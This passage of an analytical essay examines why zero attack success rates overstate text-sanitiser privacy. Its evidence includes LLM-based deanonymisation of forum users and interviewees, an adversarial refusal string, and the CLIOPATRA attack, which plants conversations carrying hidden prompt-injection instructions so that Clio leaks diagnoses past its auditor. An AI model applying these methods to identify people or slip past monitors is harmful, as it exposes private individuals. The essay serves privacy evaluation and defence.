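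A developer therefore has to measure *s* separately. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard method, in which people label a set of examples and the developer calculates the share of real positives that the judge flagged. A test in which no attack succeeded has no real positives, so the developer must supply some, perhaps from a positive control like the one Kaur recommends.

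The size of this set matters too. If the judge recognises all of 20 known successes, *s* could be as low as 86%, and the bound for 1,000 trials rises from 0.3% to about 0.35%. If it recognises 10 of the 20, *s* could be as low as 30%, and the bound is about 1%. Each calculation combines two 95% bounds, so it guarantees only 90% confidence.

Developers more often report the judge's rate of agreement with people, which can be misleading. If 10 of 100 texts contain a leak, a judge that never reports a leak still agrees with people on the other 90, but its *s* is zero. In *CI-Work* (2026), a test of whether workplace AI agents leak confidential information, the judge matched the majority of human annotators 88% of the time. Most of the judge's errors seem to have been missed leaks, and the paper sensibly treats its leakage rates as lower bounds.

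Judges can also overstate how much can still be inferred, which makes a sanitiser look worse than it is and would not produce a false zero. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) used a language model to judge whether facts could still be inferred from sanitised prompts. Its agreement with human annotators was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge rated the facts as still inferable, while the annotators could infer only 24% to 53% of them.

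### Leaks that are hard to see

The value of *s* also depends on the kind of leak. If a judge detects every leaked name but no identifying descriptions, *s* is 0.5 on a calibration set with equal numbers of each. If the sanitiser then removes every name, all the remaining successful attacks will rely on descriptions, for which *s* is zero. The bound of 0.6% would therefore be wrong.

Combinations of clues are especially hard to detect. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks a host for a juice box by the bed, a fridge that stays cold and a list of carbohydrate contents. No single request reveals much, but together they suggest diabetes. The benchmark has 5,000 messages with such clues. Language models small enough to run on a user's own computer missed most of the combinations unless they had special training, and human reviewers rarely spotted them unaided. A developer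 who measures *s* against human labels may therefore overestimate it, because the people and the judge can miss the same leaks. The same problem applies to automated auditors such as Clio's.

### Answers that the rules exclude

A judge can apply its rule perfectly and still miss a leak if the rule is too narrow. *AgentDoxx* accepts nicknames and small misspellings, but treats an answer that begins with "the" as a generic description, even if it fits only one person. Its misspelling rule can also accept "Mary Jones" for "Mark Jones", so the scoring can count too many successes as well. Li and colleagues accepted either a name or a matching web address, which counts attacks that find a person's page without naming the person.

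*PrivacyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants reveal users' secrets, counts a leak only if the assistant reveals the core details completely and explicitly. Its judge agreed with a human reviewer on 93 of 100 conversations. But the reviewer followed the same rule, so the agreement shows only that the judge applied it well. Neither would count a leak if the assistant gave enough hints for a listener to guess the secret.

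Counting masked words can be just as misleading. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a masker on 144 court judgments. The masker removed 99.7% of the direct identifiers but protected only 33% of the personal information from an attacking model that could reason from the remaining text. The scoring gave half a point for an approximate answer, such as "California" for somebody who lived in Los Angeles. An exact-match rule would have given that answer no points.

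A test may also score only one person per document. Oh and colleagues tried a rewriter designed to protect one chosen person in each court judgment, the one who had brought the case. In the version with the largest gap, it protected 47.2% of that person's information but only 36.2% of the information about everyone in the judgment. The second figure includes the chosen person, so the figure for the other people must have been lower still. A test that scored only the patient in a clinic note would miss it if the rewritten note identified her husband.

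### Naming the wrong person

An attack success rate does not distinguish between an attacker who has no idea and one who is sure of the wrong answer. In *AgentDoxx*, attackers sometimes had the right name in their search results but settled on a different answer. In 81.6% of these cases, they named a specific wrong person. The test counts this as a failed attack, but if somebody acts on the wrong name, a stranger may be blamed for what the interviewee said.

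Paudel, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Sanitization or Deception?*, argue that a sanitiser should lower an attacker's confidence as well as its accuracy. They had three language models rewrite synthetic Reddit comments with two prompts. One asked the model to hide the writer's income, gender, age or relationship status, and the other asked it to plant clues to a false value for that attribute. Llama 3.3 acted as the attacker, guessing the attribute and stating its confidence from 0 to 1.

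The researchers compare each guess with what the attacker could have guessed from the topic alone. If the likeliest value has probability *q* given the topic, the starting uncertainty is the min-entropy, *H* = −log₂ *q*. For each topic they calculate

leakage = *H* + log₂(accuracy)

confidence boost = *H* + log₂(average stated confidence)

and then average over topics. They call the averages Empirical Average Objective Leakage (E-AOL) and Empirical Average Confidence Boost (E-ACB). Suppose that *q* is 50%, so that *H* is 1. An attacker who is always right has a leakage of 1, one who is right half the time has a leakage of 0, and one who is right a quarter of the time has a leakage of −1. Privacy means that both measures are low. If leakage is low but the confidence boost is high, the text has deceived the attacker.

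These are the results for gender when Llama 3.3 also did the rewriting:

| Text | Leakage (E-AOL) | Confidence boost (E-ACB) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Rewritten to hide gender | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Rewritten to mislead | −0.89 | 0.23 |

After ordinary sanitisation, the attacker was about as accurate and as confident as if it had been given only the topic. The misleading version roughly halved that accuracy, but the attacker was still almost as confident as it had been with the original text.

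Three rewriting models and four attributes gave 12 such comparisons. Sanitising significantly lowered both the attacker's accuracy and its confidence in all 12, which is reassuring about ordinary sanitisation. Deception lowered accuracy further in 11, but significantly lowered confidence in only three, all with the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-32B. Paudel and colleagues conclude that confidence rose where it didn't fall significantly. The lack of a significant fall doesn't generally imply a rise, though the test results do point to one in two of the income comparisons. The attacker also stated these confidence scores itself, and a model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to how often it is right.

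Deception can fail if the attacker finds out about it. Gender had only two values in this experiment, and GPT-4.1's misleading rewrites reduced the attacker's accuracy to about 30% or less on a typical topic. An adaptive attacker who knew about the planted clues could reverse every guess and be right most of the time. For an attribute with two values, an attack success rate of exactly zero would be the worst possible result, because reversing the guesses would reveal everyone's true value.

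## How far does the result depend on the attacks chosen?

An attacker can reverse a set of guesses without a better model or extra information. Other improvements take more work, and several teams have measured their effect by running different attacks on the same text. In some of these experiments, one attack identified almost nobody, while another identified nearly half of the same people.

### Matching people by what they write

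The Netflix algorithm compares films, stars and dates, but most of what people post online is prose. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to make the same kind of match from ordinary posts. In one of their main tests the attacker starts with a LinkedIn profile, which gives a real name and a career history. The attacker then looks for the same person's account on Hacker News, a technology forum where people can post under made-up names. The attack has four stages:

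1. Extract: a language model summarises what each account has posted, including hints about jobs, places and interests. It also summarises the LinkedIn profile.
2. Search: a second model converts each summary into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. A program finds the 100 accounts, out of about 89,000, whose numbers are closest to the LinkedIn profile's.
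3. Reason: a cheap model picks the likeliest of the 100, or none of them. GPT-5.2, a more capable model, then checks that one pair.
4. Calibrate: GPT-5.2 gives its confidence in the match, and the attacker names the account only if the confidence is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a LinkedIn profile lists a degree from Leeds and a job in weather forecasting, and a Hacker News user once complained about rents in Yorkshire and often answers questions about rain radar. A program like Sweeney's could not link the two accounts, because they share no field to join on. But their embeddings would probably be close, and a model that reads both summaries can pick out the details that suggest they might describe one person.

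For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix algorithm to 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers, with more weight on the rare ones. Each attack looked for the owners of the same 987 LinkedIn profiles:

| Attack | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adapted Netflix algorithm | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
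| All four stages, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| All four stages, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The 0.1% in the first row is one person. The older method ranked the right account first for 5.1% of the profiles, or about 50 people, but an attacker could not reliably use its scores to tell these matches from its many mistakes. An attacker who checked every suggestion by hand could still have found them.

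Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer raised recall by nine percentage points at 99% precision but made no real difference at 90% precision. A tester who measured recall only at 90% precision would have seen no reason to use the stronger attack.

The team also tried a harder task, using people who discussed films both in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. The attacker had to match each person's posts in the main forum to their posts in the smaller ones, using only what the person had written about films. At 99% precision, recall was 0% for the older method and 2.8% for the new one. That is still low, but 48% of these people had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, the new attack matched 3.1% of the people with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

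It would be unfair to conclude that the Netflix algorithm was a poor attack. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, ran it against language-model agents on the data it was designed for. They drew 1,000 Netflix subscribers at a time and gave each attacker a few of a subscriber's ratings, with half the star ratings off by one and the dates off by up to three weeks. With eight ratings, the original algorithm found 98.8% of the subscribers and GPT-5 found 99.0%. With two, the algorithm found 60.2% and GPT-5 found 79.2%, although nobody had told GPT-5 how to weigh the evidence. (The paper's headline comparison is with 56.0%, but that version of the algorithm allowed for date errors of only two weeks.)

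The choice of attacker therefore mattered most when there were few clues. This makes sanitisers harder to test, because any sanitiser that works leaves few clues.

### How the researchers knew who was who

Researchers usually can't check whether they have matched a real anonymous account to the right person, so Lermen and colleagues built tests with known answers. For the LinkedIn test, they used people who had linked to their LinkedIn profile in their Hacker News biography. A language model removed the link, the name and other direct identifiers from the biography before the attack. For the Reddit tests, they split each person's posts into two artificial accounts, either by forum or by date. When they split by date with a one-year gap, the strongest attack matched about a third of 5,000 people at 99% precision.

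The researchers admit that both methods probably make the attack look more effective than it is. Somebody who links a forum account to a CV is not trying hard to stay anonymous, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a public account resembles a secret one. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training. The researchers argue that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the results improved when the models reasoned more.

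They accept that recall may be lower on ordinary accounts but expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over. Even if it does, precision may not, because it also depends on how many of the targets have a match to find. In the results above, everybody did. If only a share π of the targets have a match, then

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*).

Of the people who have a match, the attacker names a share *T* correctly and a share *M* wrongly. *F* is the share of people without a match to whom the attacker still assigns a name. Suppose *T* is 45% and *M* and *F* are each 0.5%. Precision is then 99% if everybody has a match, but 47% if only one person in a hundred does.

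The researchers tested this on the Reddit accounts split by date, adding 5,000 people who had no match. They report that a simpler version of the attack still has a recall of about 9% at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 has a match. For that, the formula requires *F* to be about one in a million or less. With 5,000 people, the attack must have produced no false matches at the chosen threshold, but the rule of three allows a true rate of up to 0.06%, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%. The 9% estimate therefore depends on a measured zero and has the same weakness as a sanitiser's zero attack success rate.

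The 45.1% result still shows that many of these people could be identified from the text left in their sanitised biographies, even if fewer would be identifiable in a group of more careful people.

### A zero that fell within one paper

An attacker can also defeat a particular defence by learning how it works. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE-RPS, a defence for people who post online. The first half, TRACE, rewrites their text to remove clues to attributes such as age, sex and location. The second half, RPS, adds a short string that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer.

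A program finds the string by starting with a hand-written phrase and replacing parts of it at random. It keeps a change if the change makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "I". Once that works, it looks for changes that make the next word more likely to be "cannot" or "apologize". The search can run for 10,000 rounds, but each round takes little compute because the model produces only one or two words.

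On a set of synthetic comments, Llama 3.1, a small model that anyone can download, guessed the writers' attributes correctly 57.1% of the time. With the string added, its accuracy fell to 0%, even without any rewriting. Yan and colleagues then tried two adaptive attacks. One cut up to 64 characters off the end of the text, and the other had GPT-4o remove anything that looked out of place:

| What the attacker's model received | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
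|---|---:|---:|
| Original comments | 53.7% | 57.1% |
| Comments with the added string | 1.7% | 0% |
| The same, with the end cut off | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| The same, cleaned by GPT-4o | 23.6% | 33.9% |

The string left every clue in place. One comment in the paper is by a James Bond fan who calls himself "a bloke in Montreal", and anybody who reads it learns his sex and city even if a model refuses to guess. The researchers also give a stricter score, in which the attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses. By that measure, the attack on Llama 3.1 succeeded 13.5% of the time before anyone had cleaned the text.

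The third row shows how the word "adaptive" can mislead. If the researchers had tried only the first adaptive attack on Llama 3.1, they could have reported that the defence held an adaptive attacker to a success rate below 1%. To their credit, they tried both. Their conclusion that the defence is robust even against adaptive attackers is harder to accept, because an attacker who removed the string completely would again succeed 57.1% of the time.

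The rewriting half should still work against such an attacker, since deleting text can't restore a clue. Rewriting alone reduced Llama 3.1's accuracy to between 18.5% and 22.9%, depending on which model did the rewriting. The researchers didn't run the adaptive attacks on the two halves together, but these figures are probably a better guide to the combined protection than zero is.

An attacker can also switch models. RPS requires access to the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, so the team could not tune a string on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models guessed 71.2% and 68.4% of the attributes from the original comments. Another downloadable model, Qwen 2.5, tended to start with a refusal and then answer anyway, so the team used a different string that pushed it towards a wrong answer.

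### Better searches and more background knowledge

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, held the text fixed and varied the search method and what the attacker knew. They took patient descriptions from US medical licensing exams and sanitised them with several tools, including Microsoft's Azure service for removing personal information. The attacker knew three facts about a patient, worded differently from the record, and had to find that patient's record in the sanitised set. A language model then compared the record the attacker found with the original, fact by fact.

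After Azure removed the personal information, the attacker could still get 74% of the original information. The same attack on untouched records yielded 85%, so Azure protected rather little. A more traditional test, which measures how many words two texts share, gave the Azure records a privacy score of 0.73 out of 1, while the test based on meaning gave them 0.26. There is good reason not to trust the word-sharing test, because it gave the untouched records nearly the same score, 0.71.

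The search method alone changed the result a great deal. On the Azure records, a keyword search found the right patient 36% or 61% of the time, depending on how it combined the three facts, and a search by meaning found 79%. The result also depended on which facts the attacker knew. An attacker who knew the first three facts in a record, typically the age, sex and main complaint, found 62% of the patients. One who knew the last three, which were often details such as laboratory results, found 82%. On these records, the sanitiser would therefore have looked better if a developer had made the reasonable assumption that an attacker knows a patient's age and sex.

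Background documents can matter more than the model. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, had a small language model fill in the details that people had masked in 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The best attack restored about 15% of the masked details exactly when it could consult case summaries, legal reports and similar documents, and 57% when the documents included the original judgments.

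A version of the model trained to reason outperformed an ordinary one by less than a percentage point when given the general documents, but by more than eight points when given the original judgments. Testing a stronger model without useful documents could therefore make the improvement look negligible. Even the 57% understates what an attacker could do, because a person with the original judgment could copy every masked detail from it, so the remaining 43% reflects only the limits of this attack.

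### Twelve sanitisers, one attacker

The benchmark by Krčo and colleagues instead compares 12 sanitisers against one attacker. The team took the demographic details of 100 people from US census data, choosing combinations with a more than 90% chance of identifying the right person. GPT-4.1 then wrote texts that included five of these quasi-identifiers and one invented direct identifier, such as a phone number. After each sanitiser processed the texts, GPT-4.1 tried to recover the details. A population model then estimated whether the correct guesses would identify the person among all Americans.

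The average re-identification rate across tools was 44% for texts with plainly written details and 69% for texts with unusual forms, such as slang or odd formatting. Most of the remaining risk in the plain texts came from quasi-identifiers that the tools had left in. In the texts with unusual forms, many of the older tools also missed the direct identifiers. Averaged over both types of text, rates ranged from 28% for Azure, partly because it deleted a lot of harmless text, to 88% for a tool that replaces words at random.

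With the exact list of 15 attributes, the iterative rewriter kept the rate for plain details to 2%. Adding ten irrelevant attributes to the list raised the rate to 8%, but giving the rewriter only five of the 15, chosen at random, raised it to 44%.

When the texts only implied details, the attacker re-identified 32% of people from the original texts and an average of 28% after sanitisation. The sanitisers had therefore prevented very little, even though 28% is lower than 44%. For one tool, the rate rose to 37% after sanitisation. The attacker presumably missed many hints that a better one would use. The team had tried newer models, but GPT-5 often refused to guess, so they stayed with GPT-4.1.

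The 15 attackers in *AgentDoxx* also differed widely, and testing only the strongest may not be enough because the ranking can change with the text. Li and colleagues tested attackers on 18 sanitised versions of the same 53 interviews. GPT-5.4-mini re-identified the most people on average, 22.5%, compared with 15.9% for GPT-5.1. On one version, GPT-5.4-mini re-identified nobody and GPT-5.1 re-identified two people, though a difference that small may be due to chance. In the Netflix experiment by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 did slightly better than GPT-5 with four ratings, but with two ratings Claude found only 53.3% of the subscribers, fewer than the 2008 algorithm.

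### Five attacks on the same interviews

Those 53 interviews come from a release that several teams have attacked. On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals how they use AI. The interviewees were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Anthropic had redacted some details. According to Ko and colleagues, it had removed names, advisers and publication titles from the scientists' interviews, but left descriptions of methods, equipment and people's roles.

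The interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) used a language model to pick out 24 interviews that seemed to discuss published work. An agent with web search then looked for the publication discussed in each interview, rated its confidence in each candidate and explained what did and didn't fit. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

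The agent gave its highest confidence rating to candidates for seven interviews. Li read the interviews and the publications and accepted six. A match to a dissertation identifies one person because it has a single author, but a match to a paper with several authors may only narrow the search to the team.

Lermen and colleagues ran a different agent on interviews with 33 scientists about their past research. In an earlier test with known answers, the agent had correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users at 90% precision. From the interviews, it gave names for 11 of the scientists. The researchers judged nine of the names to be right and found that the interviews contradicted the other two. For the remaining 22 scientists, the agent refused or gave no name.

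These are the published counts for the release:

| Attack | Interviews | Matches |
|---|---|---:|
| Li | 24 of the 125 scientists | 6 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 of the 125 scientists | 9 |
| Ko and colleagues | The scientists | 6 |
| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | 53 |
| *AgentDoxx* | All 1,250 | 43 |

No interviewee confirmed a match in these studies, so the teams relied on how well the public evidence fitted. Lermen and colleagues say that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of their experiment or Li's. They estimate that their agent found 50% more matches than Li's, but they also tried more interviews, and the success rates are nearly the same (27% and 25%). Ko and colleagues can't tell whether their six scientists are the same as Li's, because neither study names them.

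The counts don't form a clear trend either, because the teams used different rules for accepting a match, and the count of 53 includes cases where the evidence pointed to a small group. But they do show that a failed search is weak evidence that an individual interview is safe, since a scientist whom one agent failed to find may be among those whom another agent found.

Li reported the matches to Anthropic the day after the release. The company, which had not promised that the redaction would work, replied that participants had consented to publication of the raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that participants may have expected more protection, since the interviewer assured people in the general workforce that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. By 8 January 2026 Anthropic had clarified the consent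 terms on the dataset's page but had not withdrawn the data.

### Why an old zero can be overturned

The attack on the seventh interview in Li's study failed, but it may succeed later. The scientist's main project was probably still under review, so there was no published paper to find. The agent found earlier papers with similar methods and some of the same authors. Li didn't count this as a success but expects re-identification to become more likely once the paper is published.

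The same could happen to Ruth Alder. Suppose a clinic tests her masked note before the local newspaper publishes its profile of her. A search for a woman harbour pilot at Port Averill finds nothing, and the clinic records a failed attack. A year later the profile appears, and the same search finds her name, even though the note hasn't changed and the attacker is no more skilled.

Small yearly risks like this add up. If each released note has a 1% chance each year of becoming identifiable through a new public page, its chance over ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Even if a test correctly found no identifiable patients among 1,000 notes at release, we would expect about 96 to be identifiable a decade later.

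Better models have a similar effect even without new information. The newspaper profile may already be online, but the attacker's model doesn't run the right search, or finds the page and doesn't link it to the sanitised text. A later model may do both. Longer reasoning produced this kind of gain in the LinkedIn test, where the posts and profiles stayed the same.

If the threat model allows any public information and any available model, the set of attackers that claim (c) covers grows over time. As long as the old models and data remain available, the highest success rate in that set cannot fall:

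largest *p*(*A*) today ≤ largest *p*(*A*) next year.

The modest claim (a), that certain attacks failed on certain records, stays true. Claim (c) can be true on the day of release and false a year later, because real attackers can use tools and information that appear after the release. Claim (c) avoids this only if the threat model limits attackers to what was available on a particular date.

The search histories that AOL published in 2006 show how long released text can remain open to new attacks. Ko and colleagues excluded histories in which people had searched for their own names or otherwise identified themselves, then chose 40 with recurring places, jobs or interests. A Gemini agent with web access produced ten names that the researchers could support with public evidence. Because of how the 40 were chosen, this one-in-four rate is not an estimate for AOL users in general. Some of the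 ten may already have been identifiable in 2006, when a newspaper identified Thelma Arnold from her searches, but an agent can now do that kind of work on one history after another without a reporter.

The person in a text can also become harder to identify over time. Web pages disappear and people change jobs, so an old description may no longer fit anybody an attacker can find. This protection is unreliable because archives keep copies of deleted pages, and the agent in the AOL experiment could search those too.

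## What did finding no leaks in Clio's output show?

Anthropic's Clio releases much less than AOL did when it put its users' searches online, because analysts see only summaries of groups of conversations. Anthropic tested those summaries in 2024 and found no private information in any of them. In March 2026, outside researchers attacked a copy of Clio and recovered patients' diagnoses from its summaries.

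### From a conversation to a group summary

Suppose Ruth Alder asks Claude about her tremor and mentions that she has Parkinson's disease. Before Clio groups her conversation with similar ones, a small model describes her request in a sentence or two, with instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details. If the group is large enough to keep, a larger model reads 50 random descriptions from it and, for contrast, 50 from just outside it. The larger model then writes a title and a two-sentence summary of the group, which the auditor grades.

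Much of the protection comes from the grouping. If one description in 50 mentions a harbour pilot, a summary of what all 50 have in common will probably leave her out. This works only if the other 49 come from people who aren't trying to expose her.

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information in 5,000 conversations survived each stage. A model graded the text on the auditor's scale, where 3 means the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Grades of 1 and 2 counted as private. This definition of privacy was fairly strict, since it also covered details that could identify a small organisation, such as a business with 15 staff.

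About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, as did about 1.5% of the first model's descriptions of them, or roughly 75 descriptions. Nearly all the group summaries received a 5, a few received a 4, and none received a lower score. Tamkin and colleagues concluded that the layers together reduced errors to "undetectable levels" in their tests.

The Clio paper still names two risks. Some personal details might get through several layers, especially if the layers tend to fail on the same conversations. A summary might also reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying anyone in it. The paper does not mention the risk that somebody might add conversations to expose another user, although it describes networks of automated accounts that Clio had helped Anthropic catch.

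### What the zero counted

The zero counts group summaries, and there were far fewer than 5,000 of those. Anthropic keeps the exact number of groups secret so that people who abuse Claude can't work out how to avoid detection. In a cost estimate, though, Tamkin and colleagues assume about 100 conversations per group, which would make 50 summaries. With no leaks in 50 summaries, up to 5.8% of such summaries could still contain private information. (A table in the paper gives the sample as 25,000 conversations. That would make 250 summaries and a bound of 1.2%.)

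Even these bounds hold only if the grader misses nothing. The grader appears to have been the same auditor that Clio uses as its last layer, so any leak it cannot detect would get through Clio and also go uncounted in the test.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the auditor on 1,237 examples, and it classified 98% of them correctly. They took 607 harmless summaries from a real run of Clio and made 630 private ones by inserting fictional details such as names and addresses. Even if every error was a missed leak, the auditor caught about 96% of the private examples. That is a good result for leaks where the summary itself contains something that looks private.

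Nobody in this evaluation tried to learn anything about a particular user, so the attack success rate would be zero successes out of zero attempts. Yet Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that testing has validated that Clio's outputs "contain no identifiable private information", at least for the uses it describes. The evaluation supports only the narrower claim that a model found nothing identifying in perhaps 50 to 250 summaries of ordinary conversations.

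### An attack that barely worked

The first published attack on a system like Clio gave little cause for alarm. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a rival system from Google and compares it with a simplified copy of Clio, whose code Anthropic had not published. Each run used about 100 synthetic conversations on everyday topics, and half of the 200 runs included a sensitive one about health. The attacker knew the content of the sensitive conversation and had to tell whether a run included it by checking how closely any summary resembled it.

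The researchers report the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a run with the sensitive conversation scores higher than a run without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The attack's AUC was 0.58 on the copy of Clio and 0.53 on Urania. With 100 runs of each kind, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues warned that a more sophisticated attack might do better. Their attacker knew the whole sensitive conversation but could only read the output.

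### Adding conversations to the pool

The attacker in *CLIOPATRA* knows much less about the target but, like anyone, can open accounts and talk to Claude. The attacker adds conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio is likely to group them together. These conversations count towards the minimum group size, so a group with only one real user can still meet it. They also contain hidden instructions to Clio's models (prompt injection) that push the summariser to repeat the target's medical details.

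A colleague who knew Ruth Alder's age and had noticed her tremor might use this attack to learn her diagnosis. The colleague would already know her name, so it wouldn't matter that Clio had removed it.

The researchers tested the attack on a copy of Clio that ran on Claude models. They mixed 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, with one synthetic conversation about a patient, and repeated this for 100 patients. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, and had a list of 47 possible diseases. The attack found the right disease for 39% of the patients, compared with 22% for a language model that guessed from the same facts without Clio's output.

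In Clio's first layer, a small model was instructed to remove identifying details, but its descriptions still included the disease for 49 of the 100 patients and the age for 22. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure of 1.5% after this stage, because a description can include a disease without identifying anyone.

The 39% includes some lucky guesses, because the attacker guessed whenever the summaries revealed nothing. The paper's latest version, from later in 2026, adds an attacker who answers only when a summary seems to give the disease. With Claude models, this attacker answered for 17 of the 100 patients and was right every time. Its true precision could be as low as 84%, which is still far better than guessing.

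These 17 patients are better evidence than the gap between 39% and 22%, because that gap depends on how well the other model guesses. When the researchers gave that model some worked examples, it guessed correctly for 36% of the patients. A simpler version of the attack had beaten the model without the examples by 12 percentage points, but it beat the model with them by only eight.

The latest version also has a new headline result, a success rate of up to 65% with nearly perfect precision. This came from a copy of Clio running on Qwen, a family of Chinese models. Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude, and the copy running on Claude generally protected the patients best.

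In another test, the researchers ruled out guessing by putting a random 24-character API key, a kind of password for software, into each of 100 conversations about building an app. The attacker recovered 56 of the keys from the Claude copy. But the conversations asked Claude to reproduce the key exactly, which may have made the first layer more likely to keep it.

### Why the auditor noticed nothing

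The researchers also gave the auditor the summaries that had revealed a disease, from copies of Clio running on four families of models. In the March version of the paper, the auditor flagged none of the 205 summaries. The latest version counts only the 163 summaries from which the attacker had extracted the disease with confidence. The auditor flagged none of these and gave more than half of them a 5, the best possible grade. In its explanations, it wrote that the summaries contained no names or places and that many people share an age and sex.

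Those explanations are true. A summary about a 58-year-old woman with a tremor and Parkinson's disease would not identify Ruth Alder to a stranger, though it would tell her colleague a great deal. Nothing available to the auditor shows what the colleague knows, or that the rest of the group is fake. A more capable auditor may therefore not help much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than any in the original Clio, flagged none of the summaries. A version of the attack that kept age and sex out of most summaries also worked about as well.

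The auditor caught at least about 96% of the leaks that Anthropic constructed, but none of the leaks in *CLIOPATRA*. Anthropic's finding of no leaks in Clio's output therefore doesn't limit how many leaks like those in *CLIOPATRA* the output could contain.

The attack succeeded under the threat model that Anthropic has since published in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), which counts inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition as a privacy harm. One could still object that these summaries were not leaks, because Clio's instructions list names, locations and contact details and do not mention diseases.

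### Would it work on the real Clio?

Nobody has attacked the real system, and there are good reasons to expect a lower success rate there. The patients were synthetic, and the pool of 1,000 conversations was tiny by Clio's standards. In the March version, the researchers also tried larger pools, with an attacker who knew five of the patient's symptoms:

| Conversations in the pool | Attack success rate, Claude copy |
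|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 54% |
| 100,000 | 52% |
| Guessing without Clio's output | 50% |

In a larger pool, Clio is less likely to group the target with the attacker's conversations. This made the attack unlikely to work at 100,000 conversations, but it still extracted the disease for two of the 100 patients. Each attack was aimed at one person, so this result doesn't mean that an attacker could expose 2,000 of the 100,000 users. Anthropic's own privacy test used 5,000 conversations, and at that size the attack would probably still have done better than guessing.

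Clio also takes a random sample of conversations. If it sampled one in a hundred, it would leave out the target's conversation 99% of the time, and most of the attacker's conversations too.

The attacker must also be able to read the summaries. In 2024 these were available mainly to Anthropic's staff, so an outsider would have needed an employee's help or had to wait for Anthropic to publish the right summary. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant who writes the blog *Ted is writing things*, acknowledges this in *Research highlight* and says that Clio may not need differential privacy in practice. He objects that Anthropic's paper presented the design itself as protective instead of relying on restricted access, an argument that suggests Clio would also be safe in a more open setting.

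Desfontaines, an expert who preferred provable methods, points out that researchers have known for decades that minimum group sizes fail against people who can add records. But he admits that Clio sounded "relatively reasonable" to him when it came out, and that he did not criticise it publicly. He had seen no demonstrated risk in the design.

Access to Clio's output has since widened. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes three studies by researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, on about 250,000 conversations. The outside researchers never saw the conversations, and Anthropic's staff read every group summary before sharing it. The company published the summaries in August 2026.

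### A second zero

Before publication, Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the summaries. They had two weeks, Anthropic's threat model and $1,000 in Claude credit, and they re-identified nobody. This is better evidence than the 2024 result of zero, because the specialists were trying to find users and had capable models to help them. Still, by Kaur's reasoning about experts who learn as they go, one team's two weeks of work is closer to a single trial than to thousands.

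The team did link one group to a popular open-source software project, because the summary kept distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic ruled this outside its threat model because the link did not lead to any person or organisation. That is fair, but the link shows that distinctive wording can survive all of Clio's layers. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially and change how Clio writes its descriptions.

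The specialists could not have tried the attack in *CLIOPATRA*. They received finished summaries, but the attack requires adding conversations before Clio draws its sample.

In its threat model, Anthropic considers planted conversations but dismisses them as so difficult that the effort is "far out of proportion to the reward". It argues that the attacker would not know when a study was collecting data or what its research question was, and that the planted conversations would have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough group, and pass automated and human review.

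The point about sampling is the strongest, and it fits the weak results at 100,000 conversations. The point about automated review is hard to accept after an auditor missed all 163 leaks. Human reviewers might do better, but they wouldn't know what an attacker already knows either. Larger minimum groups would force an attacker to use more accounts, making the attack harder but not impossible.

### The same attack on Urania

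Urania does the same job as Clio but uses differential privacy. It adds random noise when it forms the groups and when it counts their members, and drops groups whose noisy count is too low. For each sampled conversation, a model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. Urania counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts, and passes only the top keywords to the model that writes the summary.

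That last model is never given a conversation or a description of one, so an attacker's hidden instructions cannot reach it directly. One patient's conversation can add at most one to the count for a disease, and the noise may hide that difference or add a disease that nobody mentioned to the summary.

The researchers ran their attack on a simplified version of Urania whose keyword list included every possible disease, which made it easier to attack. The latest version of *CLIOPATRA* reports how often the attacker's confident answers were right. A smaller epsilon means a stricter guarantee:

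| System | Claude | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
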